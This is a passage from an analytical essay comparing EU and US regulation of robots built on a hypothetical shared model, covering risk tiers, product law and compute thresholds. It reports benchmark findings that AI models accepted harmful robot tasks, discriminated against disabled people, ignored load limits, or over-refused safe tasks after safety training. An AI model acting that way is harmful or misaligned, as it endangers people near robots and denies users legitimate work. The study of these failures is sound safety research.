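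The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. These acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and four of its other articles, which cover quality management, log-keeping, monitoring after the sale and reporting serious incidents. Article 26, which sets the duties of deployers, is not among them. A factory that runs a high-risk robot may therefore have fewer AI-specific duties than a hospital that runs a high-risk medical device.

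From 20 January 2027, a notified body must assess any self-evolving stop function, but the AI-specific requirements may not apply until August 2028, about 18 months later. EUROGIP notes that the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements still apply in between. Makers can also use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to show compliance, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published so far, on quality management.

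The move also affects the notified bodies. Their joint guidance of November 2025 relied on Article 43(3) of the AI Act for both their authority to check AI requirements and the expertise they had to show. That provision covers only Section A, so it no longer applies to machinery. Until the delegated acts are adopted, it isn't clear what a machinery assessor must know about neural networks.

EUROGIP says the aim is to reorganise the duties without removing them, and that the result depends on what the delegated acts contain. This seems right. If the Commission copies the requirements faithfully, machine makers will have one set of rules to follow instead of two, with little loss of safety. Weakening the requirements would leave factory robots with weaker AI rules than toys.

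### Whether a home humanoid is machinery

It is not obvious which product law governs the home humanoid. Its motors and moving limbs would normally make it machinery, but the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the EU's low-voltage or radio equipment law.

A humanoid with Wi-Fi is radio equipment. It may also be a household appliance, though the Regulation doesn't mention humanoids. The Commission's guide to the older Machinery Directive describes household appliances as equipment for housekeeping, such as washing, cleaning and cooking, and leaves garden machinery and power tools under machinery law. A robot sold to families for laundry, dishes and tidying fits that description quite well.

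The EU listed the European version of ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, as a harmonised standard under the Machinery Directive. Because the standard covers mobile servant robots, the listing suggests that officials and engineers have thought of them as machines. But the standard also covers robots for care homes and other workplaces, where the household exclusion wouldn't apply, so the listing doesn't show how to classify a robot sold only to families.

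The legal text supports treating a humanoid sold only for housework as a household appliance under radio equipment law. If the maker also advertises it for trimming hedges, repairing the roof or cleaning offices, the household appliance exclusion from machinery law no longer applies and the robot is machinery.

A radio, such as a Wi-Fi chip, can determine which law governs the rest of the robot, including its arms. A humanoid with a 48-volt battery is below the low-voltage law's 75-volt threshold for direct current, but radio equipment law has no minimum voltage. If the maker removed every radio, neither law would cover the robot's body and the exclusion would no longer apply.

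Radio equipment law lets makers assess the electrical and physical safety of their products themselves, even without using harmonised standards. A maker may need a notified body for other reasons, such as the robot's use of radio frequencies, but under the new Article 6(1c) of the AI Act, an assessment required solely for risks unrelated to health and safety doesn't count. The humanoid therefore does not meet the second condition of Article 6(1) and is not high-risk, even though Model R is a safety component in it and the robot could badly hurt a child if it fell.

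Classifying the humanoid as machinery would usually lead to the same tier, because Annex I of the Machinery Regulation doesn't list general-purpose robots. The exception is a humanoid whose self-evolving network is meant to keep it from hitting people. A notified body would have to assess that robot if it were classified as machinery, but not if it were classified as a household appliance, so the maker's description of the robot's job can determine whether an outsider examines the network.

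### A toy and a surgical robot

Suppose two more customers license Model R. One builds a walking toy robot for children, and the other builds a robot that holds back tissue during surgery. Toys and medical devices are both still in Section A, so if the robots are high-risk, the Act's full requirements apply directly.

Model R moves the toy's legs and arms. If they are strong enough to pinch a finger or hit an eye, a failure endangers the child and the model is a safety component. A model that only chose songs would not be a safety component, as the Commission's draft says of music recommendations. For the other condition, which concerns outside assessment, the draft relies on the EU's new Toy Safety Regulation. That law sometimes lets a maker avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards, but its preamble says this choice should not affect whether the AI is high-risk. The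 walking toy is therefore probably high-risk.

EU toy law may also apply to the humanoid. It covers products designed or intended for play by children under 14, even if play isn't their only purpose. If the maker's advertisement shows the humanoid playing hide-and-seek with a six-year-old, the humanoid may legally count as a toy.

The surgical robot is the easiest case. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation generally allows only the lowest-risk devices onto the market without assessment by a notified body, and a powered robot that handles tissue during an operation is not one of them. If Model R pulls too hard, it injures the patient. The robot is therefore high-risk, because both conditions are met.

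The duties for both start on 2 August 2028, though two provisions may lighten them. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where makers of Section A products can skip AI Act requirements because their own product law already gives equal protection. Under a grace period for existing designs, if the toy maker lawfully sells even one unit before the start date, it can keep selling identical toys without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which could include a surgical robot for a public hospital, must still comply by 2 August 2030.

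### The uses listed in Annex III

A robot that isn't high-risk as a product can still be high-risk if it is put to a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. The annex doesn't address lifting, carrying or walking near people, so most of what Model R does physically is outside it.

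Suppose the factory robot's maker adds a feature that uses the robot's cameras to time each worker at the next station and sends the supervisor a weekly ranking. Monitoring and evaluating workers is a listed use, so this feature is high-risk from 2 December 2027. The move of machinery to Section B doesn't exempt it, because that move covers only systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1). The maker would have to meet the Act's full requirements for the ranking feature, even though none of them applied to the model that moves the arm.

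Similarly, if a maker advertises that its home humanoid can tell from a grandmother's face whether she is sad, the maker is selling emotion recognition, which Annex III lists under biometrics. A robot that performs a safety function in running a power grid could fall under Annex III's critical infrastructure category.

An exception covers systems that don't pose a significant risk, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural task. A provider that uses the exception must document its reasoning and register the system, and can't use it if the system profiles people. A feature that counts the boxes leaving a station might qualify, but one that ranks named workers would not.

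The table below gives the result for each civilian use of Model R. It assumes that the humanoid has Wi-Fi and that its maker sells it only for housework.

| Use of Model R | Main governing law | AI Act tier | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory arm with a separate, conventional safety controller | Machinery Regulation | Not high-risk | 20 January 2027 |
| Factory arm with a learned stop function, weights fixed before sale | Machinery Regulation | Probably not high-risk, but disputed | 20 January 2027 |
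| Factory arm with a stop function that keeps learning on site | Machinery Regulation, with a notified body | High-risk, mostly through machinery law | 20 January 2027 for the assessment; by 2 August 2028 for AI requirements |
| Factory robot that also ranks workers | AI Act for the ranking; Machinery Regulation for the arm | High-risk for the ranking | 2 December 2027 for the ranking |
| Home humanoid for housework | Radio Equipment Directive | Not high-risk | Already in force |
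| Walking toy | Toy safety law and AI Act | Probably high-risk | 2 August 2028 for AI requirements |
| Surgical robot | Medical Devices Regulation and AI Act | High-risk | 2 August 2028 for AI requirements |

The knee-high toy is probably in a higher tier than a full-sized humanoid or a factory arm that could kill someone, so the tiers don't follow the force a robot can apply. This is partly deliberate, because EU toy law has long been strict about products for children, and a fence can make a dangerous arm quite safe. A lower tier is much harder to defend for the humanoid, which may share a living room with the same children.

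### How US regulators divide the same robots

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's high-risk class. Instead, three federal agencies use much older powers to regulate civilian robots, each covering different places and uses.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) covers the factory robot. It has no standard specifically for robots, so it relies on general rules, such as those on guarding machines, and on the employer's duty to keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards. These duties fall on the employer, who is usually the deployer. OSHA doesn't approve robots before sale. If the robot injures a worker, OSHA inspectors will ask whether the employer fenced it, trained the staff and cut the power before maintenance.

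The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates the home humanoid and the toy. Companies can sell most consumer products without approval, but a company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must report it, generally within 24 hours, and the agency can seek a recall. An outside laboratory accepted by the agency must test products designed mainly for children 12 or under. As in the EU, the toy therefore needs an independent check before sale, which the humanoid usually does not.

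The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the surgical robot as a medical device. It sorts devices into three classes by risk, and it has cleared many surgical robots because their makers showed that they were substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. A robot that used Model R to decide how to move tissue might have no close equivalent, and its maker would then need a more demanding route to market. The FDA judges a device's intended use partly from its labels and advertising, including the brochure.

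The same model of robot in the same home can fall under different agencies depending on how it is used and marketed. The CPSC handles injuries to a family from its own humanoid. If a cleaning company sends an employee to the house with the robot, the company has OSHA duties towards that employee, whereas a family that employs its own cleaner generally does not. If the maker advertises the humanoid for lifting a disabled relative out of bed, the FDA may treat it as a medical device, as it already does patient lifts. Model R's weights can be identical in all these cases, and its developer may never deal with any of the three agencies unless it sells a robot of its own.

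## Checking what classification by use misses

EU law probably puts the toy in a higher risk tier than the humanoid, but that may only mean that lawmakers drew the tiers badly. There are quite good reasons to sort robots by use, and critics of the approach have to answer them.

### The case for tiers by use

Whether a movement is dangerous depends on where the robot makes it. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an instruction to pick up a chainsaw and cut a table leg. A construction robot demolishing a wooden structure should probably obey, but a robot butler clearing the dining table should not. Both robots could have the same model and arm, so testing the model alone couldn't show which answer is right.

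Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) write in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* that safety "is not an intrinsic property of models". They suggest that if nobody can show that a general model is safe everywhere, it may be better to validate each robot for a particular operating domain.

Sector regulators also have knowledge that a new AI regulator would need years to collect. The safety test in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, draws on a US database of injuries treated in emergency departments and on safety standards for industrial robots. The CPSC, which regulates home robots in the United States, runs that database.

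A developer can't foresee every use. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, point out that many of the Act's high-risk requirements only make sense once the use is known. For example, training data must suit the people the system will be used on, and the developer of a general model doesn't know who they are. The maker of Model R's factory robot at least knows that these people will be trained adults, often wearing gloves.

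In October 2023, during the final negotiations on the AI Act, Google's paper *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* asked EU lawmakers to regulate general-purpose AI only where it is deployed in, or forms part of, a high-risk application. Google argued that neither the size nor the popularity of a model predicts its risk, and that a weaker model in a sensitive job can be more dangerous than a stronger one elsewhere. Google had an interest in such a rule, because it moves duties from model developers to their customers. But even Google proposed a code of practice for the most advanced models.

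Perlo and colleagues, writing more recently about robots, take a similar position. They focus their proposals on applications and the organisations that deploy them, but they also call the safety of the underlying models crucial.

### Whether machinery law protects workers well enough

The July 2026 change to the AI Act applied the argument about sector expertise by leaving most AI rules for machines to machinery law. Trade unions and civil society groups think the change weakened workers' protection.

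In Social Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) describes a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes, so the driver has to slam on the brakes. No record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The AI Act would have required such records for a high-risk system, but the Machinery Regulation as it stands has no equivalent AI-specific duties. The ETUC argues that technical standards can't fill the gap because they explain how to meet a legal requirement but can't create one.

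The machinery industry had lobbied for the change, and lawmakers justified it as a way to stop two laws from regulating the same product. The ETUC replies that the Act already had ways to avoid duplication.

The unions' fear that the replacement rules will be weaker is better founded than their complaint about delay, because the Commission doesn't have to carry over the duties of deployers, who are usually the employers. The replacement rules may not arrive until August 2028, but toys and medical devices, which stayed under the Act's direct rules, have to wait just as long.

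Even under the original Act, the forklift's braking network might have fallen outside the high-risk class if it stopped learning before the sale.

EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal*, from a European network of digital rights groups, adds that machinery law deals with physical safety, whereas AI in machines can also affect the pace of work, how tasks are allocated and how staff are monitored. Existing law covers some of this, since monitoring and evaluating workers is still a high-risk use under Annex III and machinery law already directs designers to avoid letting the machine set the pace of work. But machinery law gives workers much less help in challenging a decision.

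The high-risk duties that would have protected workers had not started, so workers have lost no protection that was in force. But the content of those duties was known, and the Commission has yet to write the ones that are to replace them.

### Who decides what the robot is for

Boine and Rolnick object mainly to the AI Act's reliance on intended purpose, an idea borrowed from product safety law, where it works well for products with a settled use. A maker of geotextiles, the synthetic fabrics that reinforce or drain soil, follows one standard if the fabric is for a road and another if it is for a dam. This assumes that the purpose is decided before the product is made. The provider of a general model can build it first and write the purpose afterwards, knowing which legal obligations each wording will bring.

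Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* that some providers were already excluding high-risk uses in their usage policies to reduce their exposure to regulation.

Boine and Rolnick also argue that serious harm can occur outside high-stakes settings. In 2021 the companion chatbot Replika encouraged a man who was planning to kill the Queen of England, although few people would have called a companion app a high-stakes use.

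The best reply is the European Commission's draft guidance, under which small print doesn't keep a system out of the high-risk class if the provider sells it as able to do anything. In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, the blogger abeldantas, a member of the forum that advises the Commission on the Act, reports that large model providers object that this would make almost every general model high-risk. abeldantas answers that the guidance only affects providers who don't genuinely limit high-risk uses, and that providers clearly can limit them, since they already train chatbots to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions.

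The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes another reading, in which the user of a general system defines its intended purpose and may take on the provider's duties if that purpose is high-risk. This might work for a hospital with lawyers and engineers, but it seems unlikely to work for a family with a humanoid robot.

For robots, the Commission's reply addresses only part of the objection. It works for the uses in Annex III, such as ranking workers, but does little about the home humanoid, whose tier depends mostly on which product law applies. A maker that describes the humanoid narrowly does, however, give up the chance to advertise it for other jobs.

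### One flaw in every tier

Tiers by use also divide up the evidence about a model that several tiers share. Suppose any robot model has a 5% chance of a serious flaw that testing before sale misses, such as failing to recognise a hand in a grey glove. If Model R's three robot makers had used three independently developed models instead, the chance that all three had such a flaw would be

0.05³ = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000

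If all three robots use Model R and no fine-tuning removes the flaw, the chance that all three have it is 1 in 20. The average number of affected makers is 0.15 whether or not they share a model, so sharing makes flaws more likely to occur together but no more common on average.

A regulator who sees only one tier may miss a pattern of accidents across several. Factory inspectors might investigate one crushed hand and the consumer agency another, while the army may not publish its accidents. Each case looks like bad luck or a poorly designed robot, so nobody has a reason to examine the model weights the robots share.

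Defenders of tiers by use can reply that a flaw shared across uses need not cause harm in all of them. A laser scanner, for example, stops the factory arm whatever gloves the worker is wearing. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on an earlier model, describes layers of protection, from reasoning about safety before acting to physical systems such as collision avoidance. A shared model is also easier to fix, because the developer can correct one model instead of three, provided someone reports the problem to them.

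Although the scanner will stop an arm that is about to hit someone, it won't stop a robot from handing bleach to a child. How much the objection matters depends on whether robot models misjudge such hazards and make the same mistake in different settings. A weakness to deliberate attack can also appear across settings because, as Perlo and colleagues note, robots inherit it from the language models they run on.

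### What tests of hazard recognition have found

Azeem and colleagues tested four chatbots available in December 2023. They told each one that it controlled a robot with arms, listed 31 harmful tasks and asked which were acceptable. HuggingChat, running Llama 2, accepted ten, and ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, accepted eight. Google's Gemini accepted three and Microsoft's Copilot accepted one. All four failed, because the researchers treat a single acceptance as a failure, much as engineers ground a new aircraft when a critical part breaks in an early test.

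All four accepted a task that took away people's mobility aids without permission. ChatGPT and HuggingChat rejected "sexual predation" by name but agreed to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. The wording of a request apparently mattered more than the act it described. The researchers ran each prompt only once, so the counts could change if the test were repeated.

The same study tested GPT-3.5 and a smaller model, Mistral 7B, for discrimination. When GPT-3.5 chose whom to ask to carry a heavy box, it was on average 98 percentage points more likely to pick a non-disabled person than a disabled person. The gap was 67 points for cooking dinner. When it chose whose luggage the robot should carry in a hotel lobby, it favoured disabled guests by 97 points. One model's assumptions about disability appeared in three different jobs, which supports the shared-flaw objection. But the effect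 was insulting in the kitchen and possibly welcome in the lobby, as defenders of tiers by use would expect.

These chatbots are now very old, and later tests include pictures. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind built the first ASIMOV benchmark from hospital injury reports and images of homes and offices. They used an image generator to add a hazard to the images, such as a small child next to the robot. Models had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable, and the researchers compared their answers with people's. The best agreement was 84.3%, with a set of written rules in the prompt.

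*Gemini Robotics* (2025), another Google DeepMind report, used the ASIMOV questions to compare a general model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with Gemini Robotics-ER, a version adapted for robots. The two performed similarly. This suggests that much of a robot's judgement about danger comes from the general model it is built on, so a flaw in that model's judgement could carry over to every robot built on it.

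Jindal and colleagues' test, ASIMOV-2.0, covers several skills. On written scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. Their scores dropped as the questions became more like a robot's actual work. The top models scored 74% when they judged how an action would affect the risk. When the scenarios were short videos, accuracy fell by 27 points for Claude and 40 for GPT-5.

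Models did worst when given pictures and a stated limit, such as a maximum load of 10 kilograms per arm. When asked to point to objects the robot could safely handle, they broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Ignoring a load limit is dangerous in both kitchens and factories, so this is probably the clearest candidate for a flaw that affects more than one tier.

The newest test, *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026), has 1,632 tasks set in homes, workplaces, industrial sites and public places. A model could go ahead, refuse, ask a question or go ahead with precautions. In the 540 tasks that showed a sequence of images, it could also recover from a failure or call a person. A response counted as fully correct only if the model chose the right option, identified the hazard and proposed a workable next step. The table gives results for the 540 image-sequence tasks.

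| Model | Fully correct | Harmful requests accepted | Safe tasks refused or restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.5% | 0% | 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 1.3% | 26.3% |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 (built for robots) | 16.9% | 60.8% | 24.6% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B (built for robots) | 9.6% | 83.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.6% | 78.5% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B after safety training | 24.6% | 0% | 71.9% |

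The best general models rarely agree to do something harmful, but the sequences included only 79 harmful requests. A model that accepted none of them could still have a true acceptance rate of almost 4%, at 95% confidence. Small models that could run on the robot itself did far worse. Safety training on about 40,000 examples stopped the small Qwen model from accepting harmful requests, but it then held up nearly three quarters of the safe tasks. A household would probably switch such a robot off or look for a way to disable the training.

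These results also partly support the blogger's claim that providers can block dangerous uses. A large model that plans a robot's work can apparently refuse most harmful requests, though this makes it somewhat less useful. The claim is much less convincing for a small model.

None of this proves that the same flaw appears in every tier. Cui and colleagues tested tasks in many settings but don't report separate scores for each. They also relied on generated images, and Jindal and colleagues used generated pictures and videos. According to *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of the field, researchers can't ethically stage many of the worst hazards with real robots, and safety results from simulation often don't carry over to the real world. These tests mostly examine models that choose what a robot should do next. Model R also produces the movements, so it could make the right choice and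 still knock over the pan.

Even so, the evidence is good enough to take the objection seriously. A tester can check once, on the shared weights, whether a model obeys a load limit or accepts a request to hurt someone, but a scheme based purely on use assigns nobody to do it.

### Where most of the robot hours are

A tier with light duties can still contain most of the danger if it contains most of the robots. With n robots that each run h hours a day and make λ dangerous errors per hour, the expected number of dangerous errors a day is

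E = λnh

Suppose Model R makes one dangerous error per million hours in both homes and factories, and that 50,000 home robots run it 2 hours a day while 500 factory robots run it 20 hours a day.

| Setting | Robot hours a day | Dangerous errors a day | One error every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes | 100,000 | 0.1 | 10 days |
| Factories | 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 days |

The homes have about 37 dangerous errors a year and the factories about 4. Under EU law, the home humanoid is nevertheless not high-risk.

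In its 2023 paper, Google argues that the number of users is a poor measure of risk, because millions of people may use a model for trivial tasks and nobody knows the number until after release. But Google also accepts that known risks may become more likely to cause harm as a model is deployed more widely. A humanoid falling on someone is a known risk, and more hours of walking around homes mean more falls.

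A better reply is that the risk to each person matters as well as the total. A single home robot makes a dangerous error about once in 1,370 years, and a single factory robot about once in 137 years, because the factory robot works ten times as long each day. The person beside the factory robot may therefore face more risk, depending on how much of the day they spend within its reach. A regulator would start with factories to protect each individual, but with homes to prevent the most injuries.

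Severity also matters. If the average dangerous error does more than ten times as much harm in a factory as in a home, factories cause more harm in total. A heavy industrial arm working without a fence could plausibly reach that ratio. But errors in a home can be severe too. Jindal and colleagues cite US figures showing that more than half of preventable deaths typically happen at home, with falls, poisoning and burns among the main causes. Those deaths had nothing to do with robots, and people spend a lot of time at home, so the figures only show that homes contain many hazards a robot could mishandle.

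The sum is a good argument against the tier EU law gives home humanoids. It is a weaker argument against tiers by use in general, because lawmakers could move home robots up a tier or add duties that depend on how much a maker's robots are used. Such duties can't replace testing before sale, because the hours accumulate only afterward, but they could require accident reports or an outside review. If such a duty began at one million hours across the whole fleet, the home robots would reach that threshold in 10 days and the factory robots in 100.

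## Classifying the model by capability

A scheme based only on use leaves nobody responsible for testing the weights that Model R's three robots share. A capability-based tier could fill this gap, because it applies to a model wherever it is used. Lawmakers would first have to choose a measure. It could be the computation used in training, the machine's physical power or the robot's test results, and each would sort the same robots quite differently.

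### The EU's compute thresholds

The AI Act already has a capability-based tier for general-purpose AI models. It defines these as models that show significant generality, competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different products.

A company can't easily check its model against those words, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer an indicative test with two conditions. Training must have used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), and the model must be able to generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave 10²³ as the threshold in July 2026.

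The Act sets a higher threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold matches or exceeds the most advanced models and therefore poses a systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training starts because companies reserve the computers in advance. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission won't accept added safeguards as a reason. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

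The two thresholds bring different duties. The provider of an ordinary general-purpose model must document it, inform the companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Only the provider of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the weights against theft. If Model R is above the lower threshold only, its developer has just the first set of duties, which doesn't include safety testing. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

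### Model R's compute

For large language models, the guidelines accept a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6PD

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, the network performs about two operations per parameter to produce its output and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For Model R, this gives:

Backbone: 6 × (4 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ = 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP

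Robot training: 6 × (4 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 2.4 × 10²² FLOP

The total is 2.64 × 10²³, which is more than twice the lower threshold and about one thirty-eighth of the higher one. The guidelines allow a 30% error in such estimates, and an error that large wouldn't move Model R across either threshold.

One company trained both the backbone and the robot model, so the Commission would treat them as stages in the life of a single model. Many robot companies start with another developer's backbone. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. A third of 2.4 × 10²³ is 8 × 10²², and Model R's robot training is well below that, so a separate company that did this training would not become a provider. If the company didn't know the original figure and couldn't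 estimate it, the threshold would be a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²², and the robot training would still be below it.

Robot training could soon pass the one-third mark. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the robot company would reach that mark, 8 × 10²² FLOP, after 3.3 trillion robot tokens. By the rough conversion used earlier for π0, 10,000 hours of robot data is about a trillion tokens, so the 100,000 hours behind Xiaomi's model would be about 10 trillion. That is roughly three times the number needed, though a developer may skip many of the frames. The Commission describes the rule as mainly forward-looking, since few modifications are large enough today.

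Fine-tuning a model for a particular job takes very little compute compared with the one-third threshold. Suppose a robot maker teaches Model R a new task with 200 recordings of one minute each. At 50 steps a second and 1,000 tokens a step, that is 600 million tokens, and training on them once takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Even a hundred passes would use only about a sixtieth of the compute that would make the robot maker a provider. Yet those recordings may determine whether the robot folds towels or holds back tissue during surgery. The European Commission deliberately set the threshold high to spare the many firms that adapt existing models. That is reasonable for paperwork about training data, but it makes the one-third rule a poor way to detect changes in danger.

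### Whether a model that only outputs movements is general-purpose

Model R meets the compute condition of the indicative test. In its simplest form, it outputs only movements, so it fails the condition on outputs and falls outside the test.

This doesn't settle its status, because the test is only a guide to the Act's definition. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* points out that a model can pass the test and still be too narrow or, exceptionally, fail it and still be general enough to count. The guidelines' example of a model that passes but is too narrow took 10²⁴ FLOP to train and can only transcribe speech. None of the guidelines' examples is a robot, but they do mention models that play chess or video games, which output moves much as a robot model outputs movements. Those models fall outside the class if they can do little else.

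The developer could argue for leaving Model R out by starting from the Commission's reason for choosing language. A model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission thinks no other kind of output gives such a wide range of abilities. The developer could add that folding, packing and carrying are all one task, moving objects. It could also question whether a robot model is competent at a wide range of tasks when a leading one completed the dustpan task in only 32% of attempts.

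The Act's definition, however, doesn't mention the kind of output. Clearing a kitchen, packing an order and unscrewing a light bulb are distinct tasks in the ordinary sense, and a model licensed for both homes and factories will clearly go into a variety of products. The Act's preamble also treats models with at least a billion parameters as general if developers trained them on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale, meaning that the training answers come from the data itself. Model R's backbone fits that description. The case for including Model R is probably stronger if it works as well as its developer hopes, but the Commission expects such exceptions to be rare. The law firm Quinn Emanuel expects litigation over which models are general enough.

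Model R's classification may in practice depend on a small design choice. Some VLAs, including π0.5, generate a short written instruction such as "pick up the plate" before they compute the movement. If Model R did this, it would generate language and pass the indicative test. A developer that wanted to avoid passing the test could replace the written instruction with an internal signal that nobody can read. The robot would move in the same way, but an inspector would find it harder to see why.

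### How real robot models compare

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated the training compute of 26 models that researchers had tested on real manipulation tasks, using data up to July 2025. The estimates include all training of any parameters that affect the robot's actions, including the backbone. Nine of the 26 models exceeded 10²³ FLOP, and none reached 10²⁵. The table shows some of them next to Model R.

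| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²³? |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) | 2025 | 6.1 × 10²² | No |
| Helix (Figure AI) | 2025 | 8.8 × 10²² | No |
| OpenVLA (Stanford and others) | 2024 | 1.1 × 10²³ | Yes |
| Model R (invented) | – | 2.6 × 10²³ | Yes |
| RT-2 (Google DeepMind) | 2023 | 5.7 × 10²³ | Yes |
| GR00T N1.5 (NVIDIA) | 2025 | 5.8 × 10²³ | Yes |
| PaLM-SayCan (Google) | 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Yes |

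Most of this compute went into backbones. The largest amount of robot-specific training that Epoch AI could separate out was about 10²³ FLOP. PaLM-SayCan ranks high on the list because it used a very large language model, unchanged, to choose among a robot's skills.

US state thresholds are even higher. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 380 times the compute used to train Model R. California's definition has no condition about language or images, so a model that only outputs movements could in principle qualify. But the law is aimed at catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, not at accidents like a humanoid falling on one child.

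SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and AI, explains that robot designers first work out what the hardware on the robot can run and then build a model that fits. Robot models may therefore stay small. A model with 4 billion parameters would have to train on about 417 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 38 times Model R's total.

Larger backbones would reach 10²⁵ much sooner. Epoch AI's trend line for the leading robot models was at about 2.3 × 10²⁴ in August 2025 and growing more than fourfold a year, so it would have reached 10²⁵ around August 2026. That extrapolation is shaky because most models from 2025 were well below the line. Epoch AI also left out Gemini Robotics and many others because it couldn't estimate their compute. Some robot models may therefore have crossed 10²⁵ already, most likely by inheriting the compute of a frontier language model.

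### How well compute tracks danger

RT-2 took about nine times as much compute to train as π0.5, yet it mostly picked up objects and put them down, while π0.5 cleaned kitchens that were not in its training data. Both can produce text, but only RT-2 counts as a general-purpose model under the indicative test, because π0.5's training compute of 6.1 × 10²² FLOP is too low. A regulator using this test to find the robot models most likely to spread into people's homes would miss π0.5, the more relevant of the two.

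The indicative test can also produce false positives. Suppose a company trains Model R's backbone to sort parcels behind a fence, where nobody can be hurt, and leaves its ability to write text switched on. The model still meets the test because it exceeds 10²³ FLOP and can generate language. The company would then have to argue that the model is too narrow to count.

Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, criticise the thresholds more generally. Their paper comes from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank, and Amazon and Microsoft were among the members that supported the project. They argue that a single technical number diverts effort from the risks it stands for, because companies and officials end up disputing or gaming the count. They also doubt that scale will remain a good sign of ability, since developers increasingly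 improve models in other ways.

One of these ways is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Suppose a rival company uses Model R to train a copy with a billion parameters on a trillion tokens. By the same formula, that takes 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the guidelines don't count the compute used to train the parent model. The copy would be far below the threshold even if it had learned most of Model R's skills and its tendency to ignore a load limit. Meyers and colleagues note that the Commission treats a distilled model as part of the original if the original provider makes it, but not if another company does.

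A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and governments had asked for one. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) nevertheless lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year.

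The main reply comes from Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose 2024 paper Meyers and colleagues discuss. They argue that compute tends to rise with capability, that companies can measure it objectively and early, and that outsiders can check it. They want regulators to use it as a first filter to pick out models for closer review. Model R's developer could calculate its tier by hand before training begins, when no other measure of capability is available and long before there is a robot to weigh or test.

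Some evidence suggests that compute is linked to capability in robots too. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Embodied AI*, pooled results from many papers and found that robot models generally improve with more compute, data and parameters. But this is an average, and it allows for exceptions as large as RT-2 and π0.5. Compute is also hard to check. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, discusses why it is difficult to estimate compute for complex designs and to verify training runs, including runs that companies never declared.

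Meyers and colleagues suggest counting users instead, which is easier to measure and harder to game. For robots, the equivalent would be the fleet's operating hours, but those accumulate only after release. Training compute is a reasonably good reason to question a developer before release, but a poor basis for deciding how much testing a robot needs, because it doesn't measure the robot's weight or speed.

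### Measuring the machine

ISO 10218-1:2025, the international safety standard for industrial robots, classifies a robot by the mass, force and speed of its arms, regardless of the model that controls it. A robot is in Class I if each arm has a mass of at most 10 kilograms, a maximum force of at most 50 newtons (roughly the weight of a 5-kilogram bag) and a maximum speed of at most 250 millimetres a second. A robot that exceeds any of these limits is in Class II, and its safety functions generally have to be more reliable.

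These quantities matter because they largely determine how hard a robot can hit or squeeze someone. The energy of a moving mass m at speed v is

E = ½mv²

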